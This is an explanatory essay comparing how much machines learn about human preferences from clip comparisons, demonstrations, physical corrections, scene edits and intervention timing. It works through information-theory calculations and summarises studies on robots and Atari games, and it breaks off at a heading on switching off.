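Learning from live scores also requires assumptions about the trainer's strategy. According to Zhang and colleagues, some trainers mostly reward good actions and ignore bad ones, while others mostly punish. In one experiment, researchers told some trainers that the machine would take silence as approval and told others that it would take silence as disapproval. The machine performed well only if it interpreted silence the way its trainer had been told it would. In tests with simulated trainers, whether TAMER,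 COACH and similar methods learned successfully depended heavily on whether the trainer gave the kind of feedback the method assumes.

A rater who scores recorded clips would be nearly as easy to model as one who compares them. The designers could assume that each score equals the reward plus random error, perhaps with an adjustment for each person's scale. So most of this gain comes from having people judge finished recordings. The simple formula can still be wrong, for instance when contractors within one run apply different standards.

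### When a machine compares the clips

Comparing two clips is so simple that software can now do it. Given a description of a task and pictures from two clips, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in both images and text) can pick the clip that shows better progress. In the talk *Beyond Human Feedback*, Jesse Zhang recommends using such models to compare clips rather than to produce rewards directly.

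*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Google's Gemini on four tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The clips came from existing recordings of an arm that succeeded about half the time. For each pair, Gemini received the first, middle and last frames of both clips. It described and compared the clips before naming the better one. It judged 10,000 pairs in about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds per pair, about as fast as the human contractors of 2017.

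Between 20% and 30% of Gemini's answers were wrong, but policies trained on them still succeeded in 70% of attempts on average. Policies trained on error-free comparisons succeeded in 78%, and policies that only imitated the recordings succeeded in 52%. The gap between Gemini's answers and correct ones was larger on one task, sweeping an object into a hole, where the success rates were 66% and 84%.

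Luu and colleagues trained the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. They could do this because the system learned from a fixed set of recordings and did not need scores for new behaviour. They also fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, and policies trained on it succeeded in 62% of attempts.

Machines can also give scores. In the same tests, policies trained on scores from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence, succeeded in 60% of attempts, close to the result with a reward model fitted to Gemini's comparisons. On a real robot, however, CLIP's scores failed completely. CLIP and Gemini are very different models, so these figures don't show whether machines judge better by comparing or by scoring.

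*Robometer* gives stronger evidence that comparisons themselves can help with scale. Many general-purpose reward models for robots learn from progress labels, which rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful demonstration. Failed attempts are hard to label this way. If a robot carries a pen almost to its holder and then drops it, there is no obvious number for how far it got. But the attempt was clearly worse than one that put the pen in the holder, and knowing that is enough to label a comparison between them.

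Liang and colleagues therefore built comparisons from their recordings without asking anyone to judge them. They paired successes with failures at the same task, and recordings of the requested task with recordings of a different one. They also paired recordings with copies that ran partly backwards, so the robot seemed to undo its work.

They then tested how well the model could rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the correct order. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress labels alone. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54 even without recordings of failures, and including those recordings raised it to 0.64. On a real robot arm, the finished model's rewards helped raise the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes.

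A small, fast judge can also pass difficult cases to a more accurate one. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used a small model that takes less than 0.009 seconds per judgement, compared with about 5 seconds for a large one. Training on the small model's judgements alone failed. Their system keeps those judgements when they look reliable and refers a selection of the uncertain pairs to a more accurate judge, either a person or a large model. This cut the number of referrals by 50 to 80%, and by 75 to 90% when the small model had already learned a related task.

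People still do a lot of work in these systems. For their tests on a real robot, Luu and colleagues recorded 100 attempts by steering the arm from a keyboard, and people judged whether the trained robot had succeeded. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, someone had to put the objects back after each attempt. The job people have mostly handed over is comparing clips, which they did in the 2017 method.

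People now tell the machine what they want mainly through a written instruction. For one of Luu and colleagues' tasks, the instruction was "to open the safe door as large as possible". A person who also wanted the robot to open the door gently would have to write that down or rely on Gemini to infer it. A human rater could have shown that preference by choosing the gentler of two clips.

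## How much does one comparison say, next to a demonstration or a correction?

A rater makes one choice per pair of clips, while a demonstrator chooses an action at every step. We can compare how much information each provides using information theory's unit, the bit.

### Counting in bits

If an outcome has probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely outcomes are more surprising. Bıyık, in the lecture *Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Heads has a surprise of 0.074 bits and tails 4.322. Entropy is the average surprise and measures how uncertain someone is before seeing the outcome:

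H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

For this coin, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, or about 0.286 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for anything with two outcomes.

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy after a message. If a friend looks at a fair coin and truthfully reports the result, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, a gain of 1 bit. If the friend misreports 5% of the time, the listener is only 95% sure after the report, so 0.286 bits of entropy remain and the gain is 0.714 bits.

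A comparison carries at most 1 bit, and less if raters err. The 5% error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed for clear-cut pairs lowers the ceiling to 0.714 bits. Close calls carry much less. If a rater picks the better clip only 75% of the time, the ceiling is 0.19 bits, and at 60% it is 0.03. Letting raters declare a tie raises the ceiling for error-free answers to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but only if all three answers are equally common.

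A rater who takes 3 to 5 seconds per answer makes 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour, which supply at most about 510 to 860 bits. The 900 comparisons behind Hopper's backflip carried at most 640 bits, the space a computer needs to store 80 letters of plain English text. The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game carried at most 3,900 bits. The true figures must be lower, because many pairs were close calls and the reward model could already predict many of the answers.

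### What a demonstration could carry

A demonstration of T steps, with k possible actions at each step, is one of kᵀ possible sequences. It could therefore carry up to

log₂(kᵀ) = T log₂ k bits.

Suppose a person steers Hopper for 15 steps, and the machine rounds each of the three torques to one of ten levels. Each step then has 1,000 possible actions, so the recording could carry about 150 bits, about the same as 210 comparisons with a 5% error rate. Bıyık calls the small amount of information in each comparison an important limitation because the machine gets one choice between trajectories instead of an action at every time step.

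But most of those 150 bits are not about what the person wants. Two people who both want a backflip would set different torques, and much of the recording reflects the robot's body and the demonstrator's skill. There are two tighter limits on how much the machine learns about the reward.

One limit on how much a demonstration can convey is the machine's initial uncertainty about the reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) represented the possible rewards in a simulated grid by 1,000 points. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. No demonstration, however long, can provide more information about the reward than that.

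The other limit is that different rewards can have the same best trajectory. If those 1,000 rewards lead to only eight different best trajectories, a perfect demonstration can show only which of the eight groups contains the true reward, which is at most 3 bits. Repeating the demonstration adds no information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare two kinds of demonstration in a grid with two areas of high reward. A simulated expert walks straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is but little else. A simulated teacher visits both areas, which earns less reward during the demonstration but teaches the robot much more about the rewards. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, teaching beat expert performance on every measure.

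How much the robot learns also depends on what it assumes about the person. In the same grid, it did best when it assumed the person was good at the task but imperfect. It learned nothing from the path if it assumed the person acted randomly. If it assumed the person was perfect, many different rewards would lead to the same path, so the person couldn't signal which one was right.

### One formula for every kind of feedback

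To count the bits that a piece of feedback gives about the reward, the machine needs to know how likely the person was to give it under each possible reward. Jeon and colleagues supply a formula that works for comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and several other kinds of feedback. It starts from the choice set C, the options open to the person, and adds two ingredients:

- The grounding ψ turns each option into a trajectory, or a range of trajectories, because a reward function can score only trajectories. For a comparison or a demonstration, the option already is a trajectory. If the person switches the robot off, ψ gives the path up to that moment followed by standing still. If the person says "avoid the rug", ψ gives all paths that stay off the rug.
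- The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always choosing the best.

When each option corresponds to a single trajectory, the probability that the person chooses c* is

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. This is known as the Boltzmann model. With two trajectories and β = 1, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The machine then updates its belief about each reward r by Bayes' rule:

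P(r | c*) ∝ P(c* | r, C) · P(r).

If the person gives several pieces of feedback, the machine multiplies their probabilities, even if one is a demonstration and the next a comparison.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a room containing a rug to reach a goal. The reward has unknown weights for avoiding the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. They assume the person never errs, so each piece of feedback rules out some rewards.

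- **Comparison.** One path crosses the rug and the other goes around it, and the person picks the second. This rules out all rewards that favour walking on the rug. Both paths end at the goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal.
- **Demonstration.** The person shows a path around the rug to the goal, and the robot infers that it is at least as good as every other path. Some of those paths graze the rug and some never reach the goal. The robot can therefore also rule out rewards that favour a dirty rug and rewards that make the goal bad.
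- **Correction.** The person pushes the robot's path off the rug. The robot learns the same as from the demonstration, except about the goal, because the path would have ended there whichever way the person pushed.

Suppose each of these inferences halves the remaining rewards. The comparison then leaves half of them and gives 1 bit of information, the correction leaves a quarter and gives 2 bits, and the demonstration leaves an eighth and gives 3. The demonstration gives more because the person chose it over many alternatives that differ from it in different ways. A rater could supply the same 3 bits with three comparisons if the robot showed three suitable pairs.

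### Paperclips and staples

Bits measure how much the machine learns, but the person cares about how well it behaves afterward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game small enough to calculate both by hand.

A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts out considering all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Its best strategy is to act as if θ were the average of the values it still considers possible.

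If the robot receives no message, the average θ is ½, so 90 of either item would be worth 45 on average. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot makes those.

In a single comparison, the robot asks whether 90 paperclips are better than 90 staples. If the person says yes, θ lies between ½ and 1 and averages ¾, so 90 paperclips are worth 90 × ¾ = 67.5 on average. If the person says no, 90 staples are worth the same on average, so the expected payoff is 67.5 either way.

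An expert giving a demonstration makes whatever is worth most at that moment, which is two paperclips if θ is above ½ and two staples if it is below. The robot learns exactly what it would from the comparison and again earns 67.5.

**A teaching demonstration.** Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot now makes 50 of each and earns 50. For a person who slightly prefers paperclips, this pays as long as 1 + 50 is more than 2θ + 90θ, so for θ below 51/92. By symmetry, the lower limit is 41/92. The person therefore makes one of each with probability 10/92. Otherwise the preferred item is worth 0.777 on average, and 90 of them are worth 69.95. The robot's expected payoff is

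(10/92) × 50 + (82/92) × 69.95 ≈ 67.78.

**Two well-chosen comparisons.** The robot asks whether 90 paperclips are better than 50 of each, which is true if θ is above 5/9. If not, it asks the same about 90 staples, which are better if θ is below 4/9. It ends up with its best option every time and earns

(1/9) × 50 + (8/9) × 70 ≈ 67.78.

The second question is necessary only if the first answer is no, so the robot asks 1.56 questions on average.

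| What the robot receives | Bits about θ | Expected robot payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 |
| One comparison, 5% of answers wrong | 0.71 | 65.25 |
| One error-free comparison, or one expert demonstration | 1 | 67.5 |
| A demonstration with cut-offs at ⅓ and ⅔ | 1.58 | 66.67 |
| A teaching demonstration | 1.39 | 67.78 |
| Two well-chosen comparisons | 1.39 | 67.78 |
| The exact value of θ | No limit | 67.78 |

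The demonstration with cut-offs at ⅓ and ⅔ comes from the same paper, which uses it to show how the robot updates its belief. The person makes one of each item whenever θ lies in the middle third. This gives the robot more bits than any other demonstration in the table, but the robot then earns less than it does after one plain comparison. Extra information helps only if it bears on the robot's decision, and here the robot makes 50 of each item in a third of cases, when 90 of one would often have been better.

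The game favors comparisons. There is only one unknown number, the robot has three options, and the useful pairs to ask about are obvious. A robot that knew θ exactly could gain only 17.78 over the 50 it earns with no message, and a single comparison gains 17.5 of that. The demonstration lasts one step with three possible actions, so it can carry at most 1.58 bits.

The gap would widen with more products. Suppose there were 16, each equally likely to be the person's favourite. The person would give the robot 4 bits at once by making one item of the favourite. A robot that asked about two products at a time would need 15 answers to find the favourite, because each answer rules out only one product.

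### Asking better questions

A machine cannot raise the ceiling of 1 bit per two-way answer, but it can choose pairs that come closer to it. This is called active querying. The rule that Bıyık teaches is to choose the pair (ξ_A, ξ_B) with the highest information gain about the reward parameters w:

gain = H(q | ξ_A, ξ_B) − E_w[ H(q | ξ_A, ξ_B, w) ].

Here q is the person's answer. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about that answer. The second is how unpredictable the answer would still be given what the person wants. A good question has an answer that the machine can't predict but the person can easily give.

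Bıyık's lecture uses a puzzle to show how the two terms interact. Someone has three coins in one of five equally likely arrangements: HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT or TTT. They answer truthfully about the first two coins but lie 5% of the time about the third. The task is to choose which coin to ask about.

- The first coin is heads in four of the five arrangements, so the answer is fairly predictable and yields 0.72 bits.
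- The second coin is heads in two of the five, so the answer yields 0.97 bits.
- The third coin is also heads in two of the five, but because of the lies its answer yields only 0.69 bits.

The second coin is therefore the best choice.

An older rule, volume removal, chooses pairs so that either answer rules out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. According to Bıyık's lecture, it tends to produce pairs of similar trajectories, whereas information gain leads to pairs that people can tell apart more easily. If two clips are almost identical, the machine can't predict the person's answer, but the person is also unsure, so the answer gives almost no information.

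A comparison can yield well under 0.71 bits even when the 2017 system chooses the pair because its reward models disagree about it. If its three models give clip 1 a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 chance of winning, the answer provides only 0.27 bits of information about which model is right.

Comparing two randomly chosen trajectories can teach a robot little. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, simulated robots that had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. When they chose questions at random, comparisons taught the robots less than emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot. The stops usually came just before the robot entered lava, while the two random trajectories in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it.

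To choose its questions, the machine has to estimate the information gain for many possible pairs, and the person may have to wait while it does. It also needs a supply of informative trajectories to choose from.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

The same rule can choose between kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues propose that a machine should estimate the information gain from a demonstration, a comparison or another kind of feedback, and request the one with the highest estimate. The machine can also account for how much of the person's time each would use.

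Jeon and colleagues tested a version of this idea in eight simulated grids of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, so the machine had to learn three weights. It requested ten pieces of feedback from a simulated person who never made mistakes. It could request only demonstrations in one condition, only comparisons in another, and either type in the third. Each time, it used the question expected to rule out the most possible rewards. The results were averaged over 50 true rewards.

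Demonstrations quickly narrowed the set of possible reward functions, but progress soon leveled off. Comparisons narrowed it more slowly at first but eventually further. A machine that could use both made faster progress than one limited to comparisons and ended with lower regret than one limited to demonstrations. Regret is the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. The best sequence was demonstrations first, then comparisons for fine-tuning.

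The gains from demonstrations probably leveled off because different rewards can share the same best paths. Once the machine has seen the best path between each start and goal, more demonstrations cannot distinguish between rewards that agree on all those paths, but a comparison of two mediocre paths still can.

In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people chose reliably (high β) and less informative when they did not (low β). Comparisons were more informative at low β even when the person had the same β for both, and in practice β is often lower for demonstrations because they are harder to give. A likely reason is that the machine can pick two trajectories so different that even an unreliable person usually chooses the better one. A demonstrator has to choose well at every step, and the machine can't make those choices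 easier by selecting the alternatives.

The machine therefore needs a realistic estimate of β. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks a trajectory that is worth 2 points less than the alternative. With β = 1, the machine gives this mistake a probability of 0.12 under the true reward. With β = 5, the probability is about 0.00005, so the machine nearly rules out the true reward. To estimate β, the researchers first asked for five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. In simulation, the resulting estimates worked about as well as the true value.

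Given these results, starting with demonstrations is a reasonable default when people can perform the task well. For a body as unfamiliar as Hopper's, it may be better to start with comparisons.

### If questions were unlimited

The late advantage of comparisons has a theoretical counterpart. Larian and colleagues ask what a machine could learn from every possible answer of one kind. They assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) adds up the features along the trajectory and gives later steps less weight. If the person prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻, the weights must satisfy

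w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

Each such inequality rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the volume of what remains measures the ambiguity about the reward. By the paper's three propositions, the full set of comparisons leaves strictly less ambiguity than the full set of demonstrations, of corrections or of emergency stops.

Suppose a robot can take three routes to a goal, and the person likes A best, then B, then C. A demonstration of A shows that A is at least as good as B and C, but not which of B and C the person prefers. Comparisons can settle all three pairs. A full set of comparisons includes everything the demonstration shows, so it can never leave more ambiguity than the demonstration does.

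This half of the argument is solid and follows almost immediately. The word "strictly" needs more support, because the proofs assume that at least one comparison gives information that the other kind of feedback does not already imply. That seems reasonable for demonstrations, since people rarely demonstrate their second and third choices. For corrections, it requires a task with at least two starting positions, because Larian and colleagues allow a person to correct any path into any better path with the same start. If every attempt starts from the same place, corrections can reveal everything that comparisons can.

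The other assumptions are demanding as well:

- **The rater never errs.** Random mistakes would matter less with unlimited questions, because the machine could ask again and go with the majority. Repetition does not help if the rater is consistently wrong or cannot see what matters, such as the torques in Hopper's joints.
- **The machine can show any two trajectories.** A walk of ten steps in four directions has about a million possible versions and 550 billion possible pairs. Most of those answers would be redundant when the reward has only a few weights. But the machine must be able to produce good trajectories in order to show them, and at the start of training it usually can't.
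- **The reward is a weighted sum of known features.** The 2017 system had no such list of features and had to learn from observations and actions what to pay attention to.

Reducing ambiguity about the reward also does not always improve behaviour. If a person has demonstrated the best route from every starting point in a building, a reward that fits all the demonstrations will, ties aside, lead the robot to take those routes there. How route B compares with route C does not matter until someone blocks route A or the robot moves to another building.

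Even unlimited comparisons can leave ambiguity about what a person wants if they all come from one environment. If a building has no lava, no feedback given there can show how much the person wants the robot to avoid it. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this point and recommend teaching in several environments. When they carefully selected both the environments and the questions in a simulated 6-by-6 grid, demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops all led to zero regret in layouts the robot had not seen. However, their selection method uses the true reward, so a machine that is still learning the reward could not use it.

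The ranking changes when the number of questions is limited. Larian and colleagues also measured the ambiguity that remained after 1 to 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback, in a small grid with two features. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount of feedback. Comparisons came close after about 15 questions but did not overtake them. The paper describes this as a crossover, but its measurements don't show one. Comparisons may have done better in Jeon and colleagues' test partly because the machine there chose its questions.

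Corrections came third in the 2026 measurements, behind comparisons, but that ranking depends on how the researchers modeled them. Those researchers treated a correction as one comparison between the robot's path and the person's improved version. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice among every push the person could have given, which lets the machine draw many conclusions from a single correction. This is why the correction in the rug example was worth more than the comparison. Which model is more accurate depends on whether people consider the alternatives before they push.

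### Information per minute

Both grid experiments count pieces of feedback, all from simulated people, so they do not show how much a machine learns from a minute of someone's time. Measuring by time can rank comparisons above demonstrations. A rater who takes four seconds per pair answers 15 questions a minute and supplies up to 10.7 bits, enough in principle to single out one of 1,000 equally likely rewards. A one-minute demonstration that rules out seven-eighths of the rewards supplies 3 bits, which is more than any single comparison but less than a minute of ideal ones.

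The comparison rate is optimistic because it assumes that every question splits the remaining rewards evenly and is easy for the rater to answer. If the average answer carries 0.1 bits, a minute of rating gives only 1.5 bits, and the demonstration again gives more information.

The length of the clips matters just as much. To compare two complete attempts at a one-minute task, a rater has to watch for two minutes at normal speed, and the comparison gives at most 1 bit. A competent person could demonstrate the task twice in that time. Comparisons give many bits per minute only when a second or two of behaviour is enough to judge, or when the rater can tell from the end result which attempt was better.

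Comparisons therefore usually give less information per answer than demonstrations by competent people, though active querying narrows the gap. They can give more per minute if the clips are short and the pairs are well chosen. With unlimited questions, comparisons leave the least ambiguity about the reward. The 2017 contractors gave 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, far more than the 10 or 20 in the grid experiments. But the rewards were also much harder to represent, so the grid results cannot show whether such projects ask enough questions for comparisons to overtake demonstrations.

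## What is lost when the person can neither demonstrate nor correct?

The bit counts assumed that the machine could show a rater whichever trajectories would teach it most. In practice the clips come from the machine's own behaviour, so a rater can only rank what the machine already does. Hopper could still learn a backflip this way because even its early falls differed in how close they came to a backflip. In some tasks the early attempts are all equally useless, so a rater has no basis for preferring one to another.

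### Behaviour the machine has not found

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores points by climbing ladders and jumping over traps in an underground maze to reach objects such as keys. Suppose reaching a key takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A machine that plays at random will reach it about once in a million attempts. In nearly every pair of clips, both players will fail to reach the key, so the rater can only declare a tie.

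Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether demonstrations solve this problem. They used six games from the 2017 experiments and added three in which exploration is hard: Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. Training then went as follows:

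- The policy learned to imitate the tester, with a penalty whenever it failed to rate the tester's action above the others by a fixed margin.
- The imitating policy played the game, a rater compared 500 pairs of clips from its play, and the reward model learned from the answers.
- The policy practised for 50 million steps on the reward model's scores while the rater compared new clips. The imitation penalty stayed in force throughout.

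In one version, the system also produced comparisons automatically by pairing early clips of the machine with clips of the tester and recording the tester's as better. Most of the other answers came from a simulated rater that followed the game's score. The table shows results with 6,800 of the simulated rater's answers, and the last column also includes the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Length of demonstrations | Tester's average score | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
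|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 37 minutes | 71,023 | No gain from more answers | 35,000 |
| Qbert | 84 minutes | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| BeamRider | 43 minutes | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 64 minutes | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
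| Breakout | 12 minutes | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | 20 minutes | −8 | 19 | 19 |

The researchers estimate that a person can answer 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 take about nine hours. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the machine made no progress from that many comparisons alone, but it began to improve when 12 to 20 minutes of expert play were added. In Qbert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement in the games that needed them. Even with both demonstrations and comparisons, the machine scored less than a tenth of the tester's average in Montezuma's Revenge, but it did only somewhat better (4,640) when it learned from the same demonstrations and the game's real score.

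In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. In Enduro they made the machine play worse, because the tester was a mediocre driver and the penalty kept pulling the machine back towards the tester's level. When the researchers phased out the penalty, the machine improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Imitation alone also performed poorly. Adding comparisons improved results in at least seven of the nine games, although in Private Eye it made them much worse unless the system also added its automatic comparisons. Comparisons also let the machine outplay the tester who taught it. In Pong, the tester lost by eight points on average, and the machine won by 19.

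In Enduro in 2017, human raters made up for missing demonstrations by favouring promising attempts. Ibarz and colleagues thought this might also happen in the hard games, and their raters did seem to prefer clips in which the machine explored in particular directions. But the machine then repeated fruitless behaviour in the places the raters had favoured. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters also marked down clips in which the player died, which the game's score does not punish, and the machine became passive. The analysis used only one reward model per game trained on human ratings, so some of these results may be due to chance.

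Machines have since become better at exploring on their own. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, without demonstrations. It learned from the game score, with bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations, so its results don't show that comparisons would have been enough. But a machine that seeks out new situations gives raters more to compare, and the better it explores, the less it needs demonstrations.

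### Demonstrations meant to teach

A demonstrator can also choose what to show. In the 2016 grid with two areas of high reward, an expert went straight to the better area, while a teacher visited both. A rater who knows about the second area cannot point it out until the robot happens to enter it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the value of this freedom by simulation. A simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the map for the first half of the available time. The robot then started from a random cell and acted alone. Its reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each tied to a known point on the map. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights θ and had an expert and a teacher demonstrate for each. The expert collected as much reward as possible. The teacher chose the trajectory τ that maximised

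φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the path, so the first term is the reward the teacher collects. φ_θ is the feature totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The second term therefore penalises paths that would mislead the robot, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to avoid this.

The robot learned more from the teacher's demonstration, even though it did not know that anyone was teaching it and interpreted both demonstrations as the work of an expert who sometimes errs. It lost less reward when it acted alone, its estimate of the reward was more accurate, and the behaviour that this estimate predicted was closer to what the true reward predicts. This held with 3 features and with 10.

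The simulated teacher knew the exact weights and how the robot learned, which no real person does. But people do seem to teach in a similar way when they have a reason to. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) analysed an earlier experiment in which 60 people walked through a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible rewards. In one condition, people only had to score points. In the other, the experimenters told people that a learner would watch their demonstration, and paid them for the learner's points as well. These people were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

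### Where a push points

Once a robot can roughly do a task, a person may only want to fix one part of it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The person first guides the arm through the whole task. Later, when they see it attaching the leg at the wrong angle, they take hold of the arm and change just that part of the motion.

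A rater could only say that one attempt at the chair was better than another, and the robot would need many such comparisons to learn that the angle was wrong. A person who pushes the robot shows it when the mistake happens and which way to move to correct it.

Most early work on pushes used them to change the robot's path and nothing else. To learn from a push, the robot has to ask what kind of reward would make someone give it. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, it first bends its planned path ξ_R through the corrected point. If the person displaced it by Δq at time t, the new path ξ solves

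minimise ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A, with ξ(0) = ξ_R(0), ξ(T) = ξ_R(T) and ξ(t) = ξ_R(t) + Δq.

The subscript A means the distance measure links neighbouring moments, so the path doesn't jump at t. The robot does the same for the other pushes the person could have given. It can then work out how likely the actual push was under each possible reward, and update its beliefs about the reward.

Suppose an arm carries a cup past a laptop, and the person pushes it 20 centimetres further away. The robot considers two explanations equally likely at first: the person wants distance from the laptop, or just wants a short path. It assumes that they could have pushed the arm away, left it alone or pushed it 20 centimetres closer. With invented numbers, these options are worth 2, 0 and −2 points to someone who cares about the laptop, and −1, 0 and −1 to someone who wants a short path. If the person's reliability β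 is 1, the probability of a push away from the laptop is

e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.87

under the laptop explanation and

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.21

under the other. The robot's belief that the person cares about the laptop rises from 50% to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.21), or about 80%.

The calculation works only if the robot has considered the right explanations for a correction. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging the robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. If a cup is next to the laptop, the arm moves away from that too. The person may have intended any of these changes.

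One solution is to let people change the scene instead of correcting the robot. The robot repeats a motion, with the same path, speed and posture, while the person moves objects around until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion never changes, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable. Edits can also express preferences that pushing the robot's arm can't, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop. In a virtual scene, a person could swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter.

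Ngui and colleagues tested this on a simulated table where the robot had to avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it. When trained on examples that moved the arm, every model they tried learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When trained on examples that moved the laptop, the model that used each object's position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right rule. Two models that had to learn the relations between objects avoided far too wide an area, and an older method never connected the rule to the laptop. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so it is still unclear whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

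A rater could also settle the question by comparing clips in which the laptop and the cup are far apart, but somebody would first have to suspect that the robot was confusing the two and set up the scene that way. The person who edits the scene separates the objects without being asked.

### What the moment of intervention reveals

A person who is watching a robot decides at every moment whether to step in. When they do, the robot learns that its behaviour has become unacceptable and that its earlier behaviour was tolerable.

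Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using recordings of 120 people who each spent an hour supervising a robot arm that put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could take hold of it at any time. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from their corrections and that a bonus depended on its success. In fact, the arm followed fixed paths, and everyone got the full bonus.

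From part of these recordings, a neural network learned to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's motion and the position of the goal. The researchers then used it in reverse. They tried every possible goal g on a grid with one-centimetre spacing and asked how likely an intervention at the observed time t_c would have been if g were the goal. With all goals equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

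P(g | t_c, ξ) ∝ P(t_c | g, ξ).

For example, if nobody touches the arm while it moves away from the red hole for several seconds, the red hole is probably not the goal.

At the start of a correction, the robot can also detect where the person took hold of it and which way they first moved it. Combining this with the timing gave a better estimate of the goal than either source alone, as long as the researchers left out interventions in the last tenth of the path. When they included those, adding the timing made the estimate worse. So in this simple task, timing could help a robot estimate the goal sooner, but it added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal.

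*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) converted 876 corrections from the same 120 people into comparisons. For the period before an intervention, the most successful rule ranked each moment above the next, on the assumption that things were getting steadily worse. For the correction itself, one method matched 30 points along the corrected path with 30 points along the robot's planned path and treated each corrected point as better. Another method compared the two whole paths once, as a rater would after watching both.

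The point-by-point comparisons identified the goal far more accurately than the single comparison, with an average error of 0.07 (0 is perfect) against 0.70, although the single comparison's error varied a lot between runs. The comparisons from before the intervention had an error of 0.16 on this task, but they were best at predicting when the person would step in. Their average error was 0.9 seconds, against 1.1 to 1.2 for the comparisons made from the correction. A model that used both periods came close to the better source on each task, and it worked for people whose corrections it had never seen.

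Neither study tested whether a robot that uses timing behaves better. The meaning of an intervention also varies. In an earlier analysis of these recordings, Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A robot that treated every early intervention as a sign of a serious mistake would misinterpret some of them.

### Switching off, and choosing how to intervene

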